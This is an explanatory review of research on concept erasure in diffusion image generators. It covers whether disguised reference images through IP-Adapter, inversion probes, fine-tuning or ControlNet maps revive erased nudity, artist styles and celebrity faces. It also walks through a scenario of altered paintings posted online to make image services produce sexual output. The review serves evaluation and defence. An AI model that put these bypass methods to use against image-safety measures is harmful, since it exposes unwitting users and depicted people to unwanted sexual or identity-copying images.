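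Chen and colleagues looked at the pictures to find out why. SafeGen is meant to blur explicit content, and it did so in some images. It worked poorly when the nude figure was medium or small, and in some blurred images the body's shape was still recognisable. NudeNet fails on blurred images because it relies on clearly visible body parts, while the safety checker responds to the picture as a whole.

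The safety checker counts a recognisable naked body under a blur as a failure, and NudeNet counts it as a success. Which detector to believe depends partly on whether SafeGen is meant to prevent sexual images altogether or only explicit detail. The share of clearly explicit images is probably above 17%, since NudeNet misses small and degraded bodies, and well below 96%. Having people label a few hundred images would narrow that range, but the paper reports no such labels.

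At a scale of 0.25, SafeGen's unsafe rate is more than double that of the unerased model, though it seems unlikely that training a model to blur nudity made its output more sexual. The safety checker may be reacting to the blur, or the gap may come from the difference between versions 1.4 and 1.5. Running the detectors on SafeGen's output for untouched paintings would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report those rates.

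Even on the favourable reading, SafeGen removes far less nudity than the 99.4% that Li and colleagues reported for text prompts. Still, its flat nudity rate is the most encouraging result here for changing the denoiser's weights. The result fits the path analysis, since self-attention acts on whatever the adapter adds.

SafeGen also kept its nudity rate low while still following the reference. Chen and colleagues used CLIP to score how closely outputs resembled an untouched painting, and SafeGen's score rose from 0.60 at the lowest scale to 0.83 at the highest. Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from unwanted words during sampling. Its strongest setting was the only one in that part of the study whose rates didn't climb notably with the scale, but this was partly because it followed every reference less closely, including harmless ones.

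### What an openly explicit reference would do to an erased model

Nobody appears to have measured this with IP-Adapter, so the answer is an inference. On unerased models, the explicit picture always produced a higher nudity rate than the disguised paintings, which work only to the extent that the adapter processes them as explicit images. For ESD-u, the near-80% figure is therefore more likely to be a lower bound than an upper bound.

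It is harder to tell how SafeGen responds to a stronger, clearer nude. The nude could overwhelm the edited layers, or it could trigger the blurring more consistently, since SafeGen learned from pictures with obvious nudity. The flat nudity rate slightly supports the blurring explanation, but the rising unsafe rate supports the first.

Chen and colleagues left out UCE, MACE and ESD-x, so these methods have no measured nudity rate with IP-Adapter attached. The path analysis predicts that they would do worse than ESD-u.

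### Other models that accept image prompts

Chen and colleagues tested three image-prompting methods other than IP-Adapter, all without concept erasure. T2I-Adapter-Style is an add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5. SD unCLIP and SD Image Variation are complete versions of Stable Diffusion that take a CLIP image embedding, so a user would download them whole instead of attaching them to an erased checkpoint. Each cell again gives the nudity rate and then the unsafe rate, in per cent.

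| Model | Untouched painting | Openly explicit reference | Disguised reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-Adapter-Style | 0.4 / 3.5 | 15.6 / 12.0 | 12.6 / 10.6 |
| SD unCLIP | 0.2 / 2.3 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 62.0 / 60.0 |
| SD Image Variation | 2.5 / 6.7 | 98.4 / 99.6 | 95.3 / 98.3 |

Chen and colleagues argue that T2I-Adapter-Style looks much safer than the other adapters only because it is worse at copying the image prompt. Even the openly explicit picture gave a nudity rate of just 15.6%, so the low figure doesn't show resistance to disguised images. The disguised paintings did affect the adapter. The similarity between its outputs and the original painting fell from 0.74 to about 0.52, which means the adapter was using the wrong image features but failed to turn them into a recognisable nude.

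This is convincing, and Ye and colleagues' comparison supports it, since T2I-Adapter-Style also scored below IP-Adapter on their measure of how closely outputs match a reference. The rate is also in the same range as IP-Adapter's on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the scale turned down to 0.25, which is not a defence. However, the result depends on a single explicit picture, which the authors describe as relatively complex, and a simpler one might transfer better.

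Anyone who found a low nudity rate after attaching T2I-Adapter-Style to an erased checkpoint would need to subtract this effect before crediting the erasure. Erasure itself might also have a larger effect with this add-on than with IP-Adapter, because T2I-Adapter-Style sends image vectors through the text projections that UCE and MACE edit. The paper contains no test of that combination.

Chen and colleagues conclude more broadly that the risk from an image prompt grows with the adapter's fidelity, which developers are trying to improve.

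### The misled user

The paper focuses mainly on the risk that someone else can make an innocent user's request go wrong. It focuses less on people who want explicit images, since they can download an open model and use it directly.

Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone posts an altered copy of a popular painting online. A user downloads that copy and uploads it to an image service as a style reference. The service returns a sexual image, and the user, who sees nothing wrong with the reference, blames the service. An output filter doesn't fully solve the problem, because the user still gets a refusal instead of the picture they asked for, and may work out why.

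Even where erasure suppresses the nudity, the user still doesn't get what they wanted, an image in the style of the painting, because the adapter has passed on something else. With SafeGen at full scale, outputs from untouched paintings scored 0.83 for similarity to the painting, while those from the disguised copies scored 0.52. The other erasure methods also failed to restore the similarity. Chen and colleagues therefore favour changing the image encoder so that it encodes a disguised copy as the painting it appears to be.

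They also tested IDM-VTON, a virtual try-on system that shows a person wearing a garment from a product photo and uses IP-Adapter to process the garment image. They combined 20 garments with 50 photographs of people. Ordinary garment photos gave a nudity rate of 0.2%, while disguised ones gave a nudity rate of 56.2% and an unsafe rate of 83.3%. This case is more uncomfortable because the person in the unwanted picture could be the user. IDM-VTON has no erasure, so the result shows how exposed the system is, but not whether an erased base model would reduce that exposure.

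It is much less certain that this would happen at scale than that it is technically possible. The authors assume that the attacker has access to the image encoder, which is realistic for most versions of IP-Adapter because they use openly released encoders. They also assume that the altered file reaches the service intact. They concede that heavy compression could prevent this, though their examples did work on public demonstrations of IDM-VTON and Kolors. They argue for the remaining steps, such as getting many people to download the altered copy, but do not test them. As a precedent for public blame, they cite Google, which stopped its AI tool from generating people in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate images. That case shows how quickly users blame a provider, but nobody had tampered with the inputs.

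### Has anyone else found the same thing?

We know of no independent replication of the ESD-u or SafeGen results, so the measurements come from one group. The paper appeared at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and its code is public, so other teams could repeat the tests.

The closest related evidence comes from *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that specially optimised images revived erased content across ten unlearning methods. However, the study used the image as the starting point for denoising instead of feeding it through an adapter.

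Most evaluations of erasure don't test image prompts. The 13-method benchmark measures robustness with Ring-A-Bell prompts, and among the fine-tuned models, AdvUnlearn and MACE did best on nudity, each removing about 92%. Both leave IP-Adapter's image projections unchanged, so their high rank is weak evidence of what would happen with an adapter attached. *TEA* (August 2026) modifies only the text encoder and reports the lowest attack success rates against three attacks, including Ring-A-Bell, but all three rely on text to trigger the content, so its results are also weak evidence for image prompts.

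*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) goes beyond text prompts, with probes that give the erased model an image half finished by the original model or add noise partway through. On erased objects and styles, these probes recovered the concept 42.7% of the time for UCE and between 21% and 37% for the ESD variants, compared with under 10% for the paper's own method. This suggests that erasure methods can differ widely when the test doesn't depend on the prompt, which is a reason to expect similar differences with image prompts. But a half-finished image from the original model already contains part of the erased concept's layout, and it enters through the latent, where every layer of the denoiser can act on it.

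## Do erased styles and faces come back, and did the model remember them?

An erased style or face probably does come back when a user attaches an image-prompt adapter, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would feed a Van Gogh painting through IP-Adapter to a checkpoint with Van Gogh erased, or a celebrity's photograph through a face adapter to a checkpoint with that celebrity erased, and count how often the style or face returns. No such test has turned up so far, not even a few example pictures, although one may exist. Chen and colleagues reported erasure results only for nudity.

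The closest existing work is still the optimised-image attack by Liu and colleagues, who tried it on four kinds of erasure task. The attack does not use an adapter, and it keeps the original text prompt, so it is hard to know how much of the recovery is due to the image.

That leaves the path analysis, which predicts recovery for UCE and MACE in particular, and a group of experiments that probe erased checkpoints without any add-on. Those experiments address the slightly different question of whether the model still retains the concept.

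### Reawakened or copied

If someone ran the direct test and Van Gogh's style came back, the model might still have its visual knowledge of his paintings. The edit would then have blocked only the route from his name, and the image tokens would have reached that knowledge by another route. Or the adapter might have copied the style from the reference picture, in which case it would do the same for a painter absent from the model's training data.

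These explanations can both be partly true. The adapter supplies a handful of vectors and the denoiser draws the picture with its own weights, so even a pure copy needs a model that can draw thick paint and swirling lines. The adapter version affects how specific the model's knowledge has to be. The global version of IP-Adapter supplies a single vector, which leaves little room for individual brushstrokes, so a good deal of any close match to Van Gogh would come from what the model already knows. With the grid version, copying could explain more of the result.

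The balance also depends on the concept. For nudity, it leans towards retained knowledge. Unedited Stable Diffusion was trained on a great many images of bodies, and any model that draws people well already has most of what it needs to draw them nude, so an explicit reference image mainly has to trigger that ability.

A famous style that returns after erasure could come from the model's training or from the reference image. The unedited model can clearly reproduce Van Gogh's style, since a style classifier attributes 76% of its pictures from Van Gogh prompts to him. But his palette and brushwork are visible in any one of his paintings, so a model trained only on his contemporaries might imitate him passably from a single reference.

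The model almost certainly never learned a private person's face, so an eraser has nothing to remove and the adapter has to take the identity from the photograph. A celebrity's face could come from either the model or the adapter, because the model learned to associate the face with a name, but a face adapter could supply the same face without relying on what the model learned.

Asking for something the reference doesn't show could help distinguish remembering from copying. Given a photograph taken from the front, a model that still encodes the person's face might draw the correct profile, while one that only copies the photograph would have to estimate it.

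### Recovering a picture without a prompt

The main evidence for retained knowledge comes from text-free inversion, which looks for the starting noise from which an erased model reproduces a given picture under an empty prompt. With a deterministic sampler each starting noise leads to exactly one picture, so in principle one can run the sampler backwards. Each backward step has to satisfy

$$z_t = C_1(t)\,z_{t-1} + C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)$$

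where *z*<sub>0</sub> is the latent of the picture, *z<sub>t</sub>* is the latent at noise level *t*, the *C* terms are constants from the noise schedule, and *ε<sub>θ</sub>* is the erased model's noise prediction. The unknown *z<sub>t</sub>* appears on both sides. Standard inversion avoids the problem by feeding the network *z*<sub>*t*−1</sub> instead, but without a prompt the small errors pile up and the result loses the brushwork. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, adjust *z<sub>t</sub>* until the two sides agree. They then run the same erased model forwards from the noise they found, still with an empty prompt, and a classifier checks whether the concept is there.

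The group's follow-up, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), corrects a serious flaw in that probe. A third paper, *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses the corrected probe alongside six text-based attacks, which search for prompts or embeddings that revive the concept. The table gives the recovery rate for Van Gogh's style on Stable Diffusion 1.4, based on 50 cases for the TINA+ probe. RECE repeatedly removes embeddings that still trigger the concept, and STEREO alternates between searching for such triggers and erasing again.

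| Model | Ordinary prompts | Best of six text-based attacks | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76% | 96% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 60% |
| MACE | 4% | 56% | 72% |
| RECE | 18% | 64% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% |

The unedited model's 76% is probably close to the highest possible score on this probe, because the team made the target pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the classifier doesn't recognise all of that model's own Van Goghs. Compared with that, AdvUnlearn's 68% is nearly full recovery, although five of the six text attacks scored 2% or less on it. The sixth, which learns a new embedding from example pictures, reached 44%. When Xiang and colleagues examined this attack's outputs on erased models, they found mostly portraits of Van Gogh himself instead of other scenes in his style.

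The gap is even larger for faces. In the *TINA+* experiments, Xiang and colleagues erased Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert, and counted a recovery only when a celebrity detector's top prediction was the right person. With ESD, two of the text attacks already recovered each face at least 90% of the time. With STEREO, five text attacks recovered nobody, while TINA+ recovered Swift in 94% of cases, Lambert in 64% and Musk in 46%. Differences of a few points mean little because the detector makes mistakes. The VisualErase paper reports eight outputs that it counted as Swift but that look nothing like her.

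The probe also worked on objects such as churches and parachutes, with average recovery between 75% and 89.5% across eight erasure methods. The recovery rate for nudity depends heavily on the detector. NudeNet found nudity in 97% of the pictures that TINA+ recovered from STEREO. In VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues replaced NudeNet with a vision-language model because NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. The rate for STEREO then fell to 47.5%, but the unedited model scored only 42.4% on the same test, so STEREO still offered no protection against this probe.

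All these inversion figures come from one group, and the VisualErase numbers for existing methods largely repeat those in TINA+. The group also proposes its own defence, so it has some interest in showing that the others fail.

### What an untrained network can reproduce

Inversion starts from a picture of the concept, so getting the concept back may not show that the model remembered it. If someone feeds in a Van Gogh and gets a Van Gogh back, the method may only have stored the painting in the noise.

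The first TINA paper called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the knowledge persists, but didn't test whether the procedure could also succeed on a network without that knowledge. TINA+ ran the original procedure on an untrained U-Net with random weights and "recovered" Van Gogh in 60% of cases and Taylor Swift in 88%. The same procedure had recovered Van Gogh from a model erased with STEREO in only 44% of cases, less often than from the untrained network. The first paper's conclusion may still be right, but its evidence didn't establish it.

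Xiang and colleagues traced the false recoveries to latents that don't behave like noise. A picture's latent should gain energy (the sum of its squared entries) as noise replaces the picture. The expected value at step *t* is

$$m_t = \bar{\alpha}_t \lVert z_0 \rVert^2 + (1-\bar{\alpha}_t)D$$

where *D* is the number of entries in the latent and *ᾱ<sub>t</sub>* falls from 1 towards 0. On the random network the energy moved in the opposite direction. TINA+ penalises latents whose energy drops far below *m<sub>t</sub>*, and it begins the inversion from a slightly noised copy of the picture. With both changes, recovery from the random network fell to 0% for Van Gogh and for Swift, while the rates on erased models stayed as high as those above.

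This rules out the crudest form of copying, but it doesn't settle whether the model remembered the concept, because a random network is a very weak baseline. A trained generator that had never seen Van Gogh would still have learned what oil paint, wheat fields and night skies look like, and people routinely use inversion to reproduce and edit real photographs. Such a model might well reproduce an unfamiliar painting along a path with normal energy. The energy check also measures only one number per step, and a latent can have the right total while still carrying a lot of information about the picture. The comparison still lacks a control model trained without the concept.

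*TINA+* also reports that when ESD-erased models start from the recovered noise, their internal activations form separate clusters for tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, while the noise itself does not cluster this way. I would not put much weight on this, because a network generating an image of a fish should have different activations from one generating a church, regardless of what led it to generate the fish.

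*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) used inversion in a similar way and measured how probable the recovered noise was. The noise recovered from images of erased concepts was as likely as the noise recovered from ordinary images, and the paper concludes that erased models don't forget. This is a sensible check against solutions that depend on very improbable noise. But it has the same gap, since nobody knows whether a model that never learned the concept would need less likely noise.

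Some details in the inversion results do suggest that the models retained knowledge of what was erased. Xiang and colleagues show failures on STEREO that recovered a painting's layout but not its brushwork or colours. The noise evidently carried the composition, while the model had to supply the style, which STEREO had damaged. The celebrity results also vary by checkpoint, more than they should if the target picture alone determined the result. The target pictures, which the team generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4, gave rates of 94% to 98% on ESD for all three people, so Musk's pictures weren't harder to reproduce, yet his rate under STEREO was half of Swift's.

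### Probes that supply less of the picture

In the NeurIPS paper *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tried several probes, some of which use much less of the picture than inversion does. They distinguish two ways an erasure method might work. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from the concept but leaves the knowledge in place, while destruction-based removal makes the model less likely to produce the concept under any conditions.

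They erased ten objects and three art styles with seven methods. The table gives the preprint's average recovery rates, which aren't specific to styles. "Extra noise" means adding random noise after every denoising step, with the original prompt and no reference picture. In the next two columns, the unedited model performs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the picture. The last column measures collateral damage by how often a classifier still recognises unrelated concepts.

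| Method | Ordinary prompt | Extra noise | First 5 steps supplied | First 10 steps supplied | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
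| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

Task Vector first trains the model towards the concept and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely.

The noise probe is the most useful for this question because it supplies no picture to copy, so whatever comes back has to come from the weights. The team ran the probe several times per case and kept the output closest to the concept, which inflates the rates. UCE already lets the concept through 4.4% of the time, and seven independent tries at that rate would produce at least one hit in about 27% of cases, so luck alone could account for its measured 21.9%. The same calculation for ESD-u gives about 7%, far below the measured 27.7%. This hardly matters for retained knowledge, though, because a church can only appear by luck if the weights can draw one.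 I think the case for retained knowledge is strong for UCE and both versions of ESD.

The evidence on STEREO is less clear. Its recovery rate rises from 1.1% with no picture to 3.2% and then 21.2% as the unedited model generates more of the picture, and TINA+ got 46% for Van Gogh by starting from a complete picture. The TINA+ figure comes from a different test, so the comparison is loose, but the pattern is what we would expect if the model were copying. However, the model erased with gradient ascent received the same kind of half-finished pictures and completed only 3.2% of them, so a partial picture isn't enough by itself. STEREO and gradient ascent also seriously damaged unrelated concepts, so it's hard to tell whether a low rate means that the model lost the concept or just draws worse in general.

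Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also masked out part of a picture and had the erased model fill the hole. The model erased with Task Vector, which had resisted optimised prompts, filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*. The classifier scores don't separate the methods well, with every erased model between 61.7% and 69.1%, because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the unmasked parts. The model may also simply continue the brushwork around the hole. The published version of the study adds a probe in which a separate classifier steers the denoising towards the concept. That classifier has learned the concept, so it also brings in outside information.

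The team concludes that most existing methods rely on avoidance. This fits the three methods for which the noise probe works best, but the evidence for the more aggressive methods depends on probes that provide part of the answer.

Fine-tuning runs into the same difficulty. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, report that a small amount of extra training often restores concepts erased by UCE and ESD. One of their two methods is DreamBooth, which is normally used to teach a model a new subject from a few photographs. They call this a potential paradox, since the personalisation tools that people want will also undo erasure. But because DreamBooth can teach a model unfamiliar subjects, its success can't show that the model remembered the erased one. A more informative test would measure whether an erased model relearns a concept faster than a model that never had it. Their other method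 reverses ESD's training signal. In their formula, that signal seems to come from the original model's predictions, in which case the erased model is learning the concept again from the original.

### What the answer changes

Whether retained knowledge counts as a failure depends on what the developer promised. *Forget-Me-Not* (2023), an early erasure method, defines forgetting as separating a concept's prompts from its visual content, so that the model keeps as much of its generative ability as possible. By that definition, a model has forgotten Van Gogh if it can still paint like him but doesn't when a prompt names him. An artist who hears that a company has "removed" her style would probably think the model can no longer reproduce it.

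If the model still remembers an erased style, a developer could respond with a deeper edit, which gives artists some hope. If the adapter instead copies the style from the reference image, one painting posted online is enough to imitate it, and a better eraser won't help. Gandikota and colleagues erased the styles of several modern artists, including Kelly McKernan, Kilian Eng and Thomas Kinkade. They compared pictures before and after the edit using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, and found changes of 0.32 to 0.40 for the erased styles and about 0.21 for other styles. Those figures show that the edit responds to an artist's name, but they don't measure its effect when a user supplies a reference painting.

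Most of the style evidence also concerns Van Gogh, whose work is all over the web. A generator has probably learned much less about a living illustrator's style, so more of any imitation would have to come from the reference picture itself. If so, deeper erasure would do less to protect living illustrators, who have the most to lose from imitation.

The picture harms the person it depicts, whatever the model knew beforehand. A private person gains nothing from erasure, because even a model retrained from scratch without any photograph of her could still receive one through a face adapter. For a celebrity, erasing the name stops casual requests, and removing the knowledge as well would stop people from recovering the likeness with clever prompts. But photographs of celebrities are easy to find and give to a face adapter. The inversion results are less alarming in practice than they sound,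 because TINA+ only reproduces a picture the user already has, while a face adapter can put the face into a new scene.

A company that hosts a model and accepts reference images needs to know whether the model retained an erased concept or copied it from the image. If the model retained it, the company has reason to look for an erasure method that reaches the visual layers, whereas copying would mean checking what users upload and what the model returns. A host that accepts only text can mostly ignore the distinction and concentrate on resistance to adversarial prompts. Until someone runs the control with a model that never learned the concept, hosts that accept images would be wise to plan for copying, because better erasure won't be enough to prevent it.

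## Can a pose, depth or edge map bring back what was erased?

A structural map can probably bring back an erased object or a naked body if the concept is recognizable from its shape, but probably not a painter's style unless the map also records brushwork. These are predictions based on how the add-ons work, because there seems to be no published experiment that attaches a structural control to an erased checkpoint and counts how often the concept returns.

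ControlNet, the best-known structural control, contains a copy of half of the original denoiser, and that copy takes the user's prompt as input. Erasing a concept from a checkpoint doesn't change the copy, so an erased word may still have an effect there.

### How ControlNet connects to the denoiser

*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) starts from the U-Net of Stable Diffusion, which has 12 encoder blocks, a middle block and 12 decoder blocks. The encoder shrinks the features from a 64 × 64 grid to 8 × 8, and the decoder expands them again. Skip connections carry the encoder's outputs directly to the decoder, which would otherwise lose fine detail.

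ControlNet freezes all 25 blocks and makes a trainable copy of the encoder and the middle block. For a single block *F* with weights Θ, the combined output is

$$y_c = F(x;\Theta) + Z_2\big(F(x + Z_1(c);\,\Theta_c)\big)$$

where *x* is the features entering the block, *c* is the encoded map and Θ<sub>c</sub> is the copy's weights. *Z*<sub>1</sub> and *Z*<sub>2</sub> are zero convolutions, small layers whose weights and biases all start at zero. At the first training step the second term is therefore zero, and the output is exactly what the original block would give. The copy starts to count only as training moves the zero convolutions away from zero.

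In the full model, a small network turns the 512 × 512 map into a 64 × 64 grid of features. The copy processes these features and the noisy latent much as the original encoder would. Its 13 outputs pass through zero convolutions, and ControlNet adds the results to the 12 skip connections and the output of the middle block. The frozen decoder then uses these sums.

A pose, depth or edge map influences the picture through numbers added to the denoiser's features, while IP-Adapter feeds its reference image through a separate attention path. Editing the text projections can't directly remove either signal.

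### The copy and the erased word

If ControlNet is attached to an erased checkpoint, the decoder receives at each skip connection

$$\hat{s}_i = s_i(z_t, c_t;\,\theta_{\text{erased}}) + Z_i\big(s_i(z_t, c_t, m;\,\theta_{\text{copy}})\big)$$

Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is the noisy latent, *c<sub>t</sub>* is the text vectors, *m* is the map, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the output of encoder block *i*. Both terms use the same prompt, but only the first contains the edited weights. *OmniControlNet* (2024) also defines the copy's output as a function of the map, the latent, the timestep and the text. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 text cross-attention layers, seven of them in the encoder and middle block. ControlNet copies those blocks, so it has its own seven sets of text key and value projections, which started as copies of the original model's.

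Suppose a developer uses UCE to map "church" to something neutral, and a user then types "church" with ControlNet attached. All the denoiser's cross-attention layers process the word as its neutral substitute, but ControlNet's copy of the encoder still processes it as "church". The copy can then pass features derived from the word to the decoder, along with those from the map.

This is an inference from the design, and its weak point is that the copy may not pass on much of what it reads. The copy does seem to keep its pretrained knowledge, presumably including its ability to interpret text. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the zero convolutions with randomly initialised ones, performance fell to about the level of a version without the copy. They attribute this drop to training destroying the copy's pretrained backbone.

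But training put little pressure on the copy to learn to transmit a caption's meaning. The frozen denoiser received the same caption and could already draw what it described, so the zero convolutions mainly needed to carry the layout, which the caption left out. Even if the copy represents "church" well, it might add almost nothing about churches beyond the shape in the map.

I am reluctant to dismiss the effect of the concept's name in the prompt. Skip connections can carry information about a named concept, because *DuMo* (2025) uses them for erasure. Its erasing module takes the prompt and the latent as inputs and feeds its output through zero convolutions into the skip connections, leaving the original features unchanged. *DuMo* finds that the effect differs between groups of skip connections. However, *DuMo* trained its module for this purpose, and nobody trained ControlNet to restore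 a concept.

The other is classifier-free guidance. The copy receives the erased word in the prompted run and an empty text in the unprompted run. Guidance multiplies the difference between the two runs, which includes any trace of the word that reaches the output, so even a faint trace may matter.

### What the copy learned from blank captions

During training, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the captions with empty text so that ControlNet would learn to recognise the content of a map directly, as a replacement for the prompt. In their examples, it identifies the shapes in an edge map, a depth map or a sketch and draws them without any text.

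Erasure can have an effect similar to leaving the prompt empty. UCE, for instance, maps "nudity" to the empty prompt, so the edited denoiser behaves as if the word weren't there. ControlNet learned to fill in missing content from the map under those conditions. An erased object with a distinctive outline could come back this way even if ControlNet's trainable copy of the encoder ignored words.

The theorem in *TRACE* helps separate this effect from the copy's reading of the prompt. It proves that a perfectly edited model is equivalent to the original model with a substitute word. The equivalence still holds with an image prompt but not with ControlNet, because the copy reads the concept word alongside the edited model and the substitute alongside the original. If the user leaves the concept out of the prompt, though, the copy reads the same text with both models, and a perfectly edited model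 should draw whatever the original would draw from that map. Whether a depth map of a nude brings back nudity under a neutral prompt therefore depends mostly on what unerased Stable Diffusion does with it.

Erasure methods differ in how much of this they can affect.

| Method | Does the copy read the erased word normally? | Edited parts that act on the copy's output |
|---|---|---|
| UCE, MACE, ESD-x | Yes | Decoder cross-attention, which mainly suppresses the word |
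| AdvUnlearn (text-encoder form) | No, if it shares the edited text encoder | None |
| ESD-u | Yes | Decoder self-attention and convolutions |
| SafeGen | Yes | Decoder self-attention |
| SAFREE | No, if the code gives it the filtered prompt | Filter on latent features |

AdvUnlearn does better here than the other text-keyed methods because it changes the text vectors before they reach any part of the denoiser, so the copy receives the altered vectors too. But the copy can still recognise a shape in the map.

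ESD-u and SafeGen can damp the copy's contribution only in the decoder, where it enters. The edited encoder still has some influence, because at the next denoising step it processes a latent that already contains whatever the copy helped produce.

### T2I-Adapter reads only the map

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *T2I-Adapter*, designed a structural control with no copy in it. (The T2I-Adapter-Style that Chen and colleagues tested on nudity is a related add-on for reference images.) The structural version is a small network of about 77 million parameters that shrinks the map and extracts features at four resolutions. It adds each set to the matching stage of the U-Net encoder:

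$$\hat{F}^{\,i}_{\text{enc}} = F^{\,i}_{\text{enc}} + F^{\,i}_{c}, \qquad i \in \{1,2,3,4\}$$

The features *F<sub>c</sub>* depend only on the map, not on the prompt, the latent or the timestep, so the add-on runs once per picture instead of once per step. Mou and colleagues argue that such a small network can work because it only learns to translate a map into features the generator can already use, rather than learning new abilities.

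T2I-Adapter therefore cannot carry the meaning of a forbidden word into an erased checkpoint. It can only supply shape or colour, which the edited model must interpret. Its features also enter earlier than ControlNet's and pass through later stages of the encoder, the middle block and the decoder, so a method such as ESD-u can damp them in more edited layers.

The add-on should still run on an erased model. Mou and colleagues trained it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached it without retraining to version 1.5 and to a community model, Anything-V4.0. Zhang and colleagues did the same with ControlNet on two community models, Comic Diffusion and Protogen 3.4. Both groups offer example pictures as evidence, and none of these models had a concept erased.

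### Separating the copy from the map

Running ControlNet and T2I-Adapter with the same map on the same erased checkpoint would help show whether the map or ControlNet's unedited copy brings the concept back. If an erased church came back with both, the map would be enough to explain it. If it came back only with ControlNet, the unedited copy would be the likely cause.

The comparison could mislead because ControlNet might simply follow maps more closely than T2I-Adapter. A tester could check this by extracting a new map from each output and comparing it with the one supplied. The tester would also need to run both add-ons on the unerased model, since T2I-Adapter may fail to produce a church from that map even when nothing has been erased.

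A tester can learn more by giving the copy and the edited denoiser different prompts. In each row below, the edited denoiser's prompt names the concept.

| Add-on | Prompt given to the copy | Map | What could bring the concept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-Adapter | No copy | Shows the concept | The map |
| ControlNet | Neutral | Shows the concept | The map, and the copy's recognition of it |
| ControlNet | Names the concept | Shows the concept | The map, its recognition, and the unedited reading of the word |
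| ControlNet | Names the concept | Unrelated | The unedited reading of the word |

The last row is the most direct test of how the copy responds to the word. If the map shows a plain hillside and a church appears on it, the map can't have caused the church. The erased model would also need to be run without any add-on, as a baseline, because models still generate some churches when erasure is imperfect.

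ControlNet-lite, built by Zhang and colleagues, would be an even closer baseline for ControlNet than T2I-Adapter. It replaces each copied block with a single convolution layer but otherwise keeps the design. The researchers generated images from segmentation maps, which label each region of a scene, and then segmented the results to measure how well the regions matched. ControlNet scored 0.35 and ControlNet-lite 0.32, compared with 0.58 for real photographs, and scores varied across images by much more than the difference between the two models. But when the prompt was missing or didn't fully describe the objects, ControlNet-lite failed and ControlNet succeeded. The copied blocks evidently contribute more to recognizing objects than to following the layout, and an erased model would need them for that recognition.

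### What each kind of map carries

A map can restore only what it records or what the model can infer from it. If the same map could have come from two pictures, one with the erased concept and one without, something other than the map must determine which one the model draws.

| Map | What it records | What it might help restore | What it can't carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | Positions of the joints | A characteristic pose | Clothing, style, a face |
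| Depth | Rough three-dimensional shape | Objects, an unclothed body | Colour, brushwork |
| Soft edges | Outlines and strong internal lines | Objects, a body, some brushwork, facial features | Colour |
| Colour grid (T2I-Adapter) | Coarse blocks of colour | A painter's palette | Shapes, brushwork |

A pose skeleton is the easiest case. A skeleton extracted from a Van Gogh portrait could be identical to one extracted from a photograph of someone sitting the same way, so it shouldn't restore his style. If the style did come back with only a skeleton attached, the most likely cause would be the erased model's response to his name in the prompt. Skeletons are therefore a weak threat, but also a useful check on whether his name still triggers the style.

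When the erased concept is nudity, a skeleton fixes the figure's pose but doesn't indicate whether the figure is dressed. Given a neutral prompt, the original model would normally draw clothes, and the erased model should too. Some poses are more common in nude pictures than in other pictures, and the copy could in principle respond to that, but I expect the effect to be small.

A depth map records the surface of a body, so loose clothing looks different from bare skin, but tight clothing may not. In many cases, the model therefore determines whether the generated figure is clothed. Depth maps also capture objects well, since a church with a steeple has a recognisable shape from most angles. I expect depth maps to restore erased objects much better than erased nudity, and to do very little to restore erased styles, because a painting's depth map describes the scene and almost nothing about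 the paint.

Of these maps, soft-edge maps preserve the most of an erased painting style. Unlike a thin line drawing, a soft-edge map records edges with varying strength, and in a painting with heavy strokes many of those edges are the strokes themselves. A soft-edge map of *The Starry Night* would keep much of the swirling sky. It would lack colour, but editing a denoiser to treat "Van Gogh" as "art" does not strongly push it to turn the swirls into smooth cloud. The result might look a lot like Van Gogh, though mostly because the map copied his drawing.

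But there is some evidence that even a soft-edge map and a depth map together don't force a style or a face onto the output. To build the training data for VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues needed realistic versions of pictures in Van Gogh's style with the scene unchanged. They extracted both maps from each of 100 pictures, fed them to ControlNets, and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make ten realistic versions of each picture. They edited celebrity photographs in the same way, which replaced the person's identity but kept the pose and expression.

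However, they used an unerased model and asked for pictures without the concept, which works against whatever the maps preserve. They also discarded any candidate in which the concept survived, and the main paper doesn't report how many they discarded. A map might well restore a style that the prompt doesn't mention, even if it can't preserve one that the prompt opposes.

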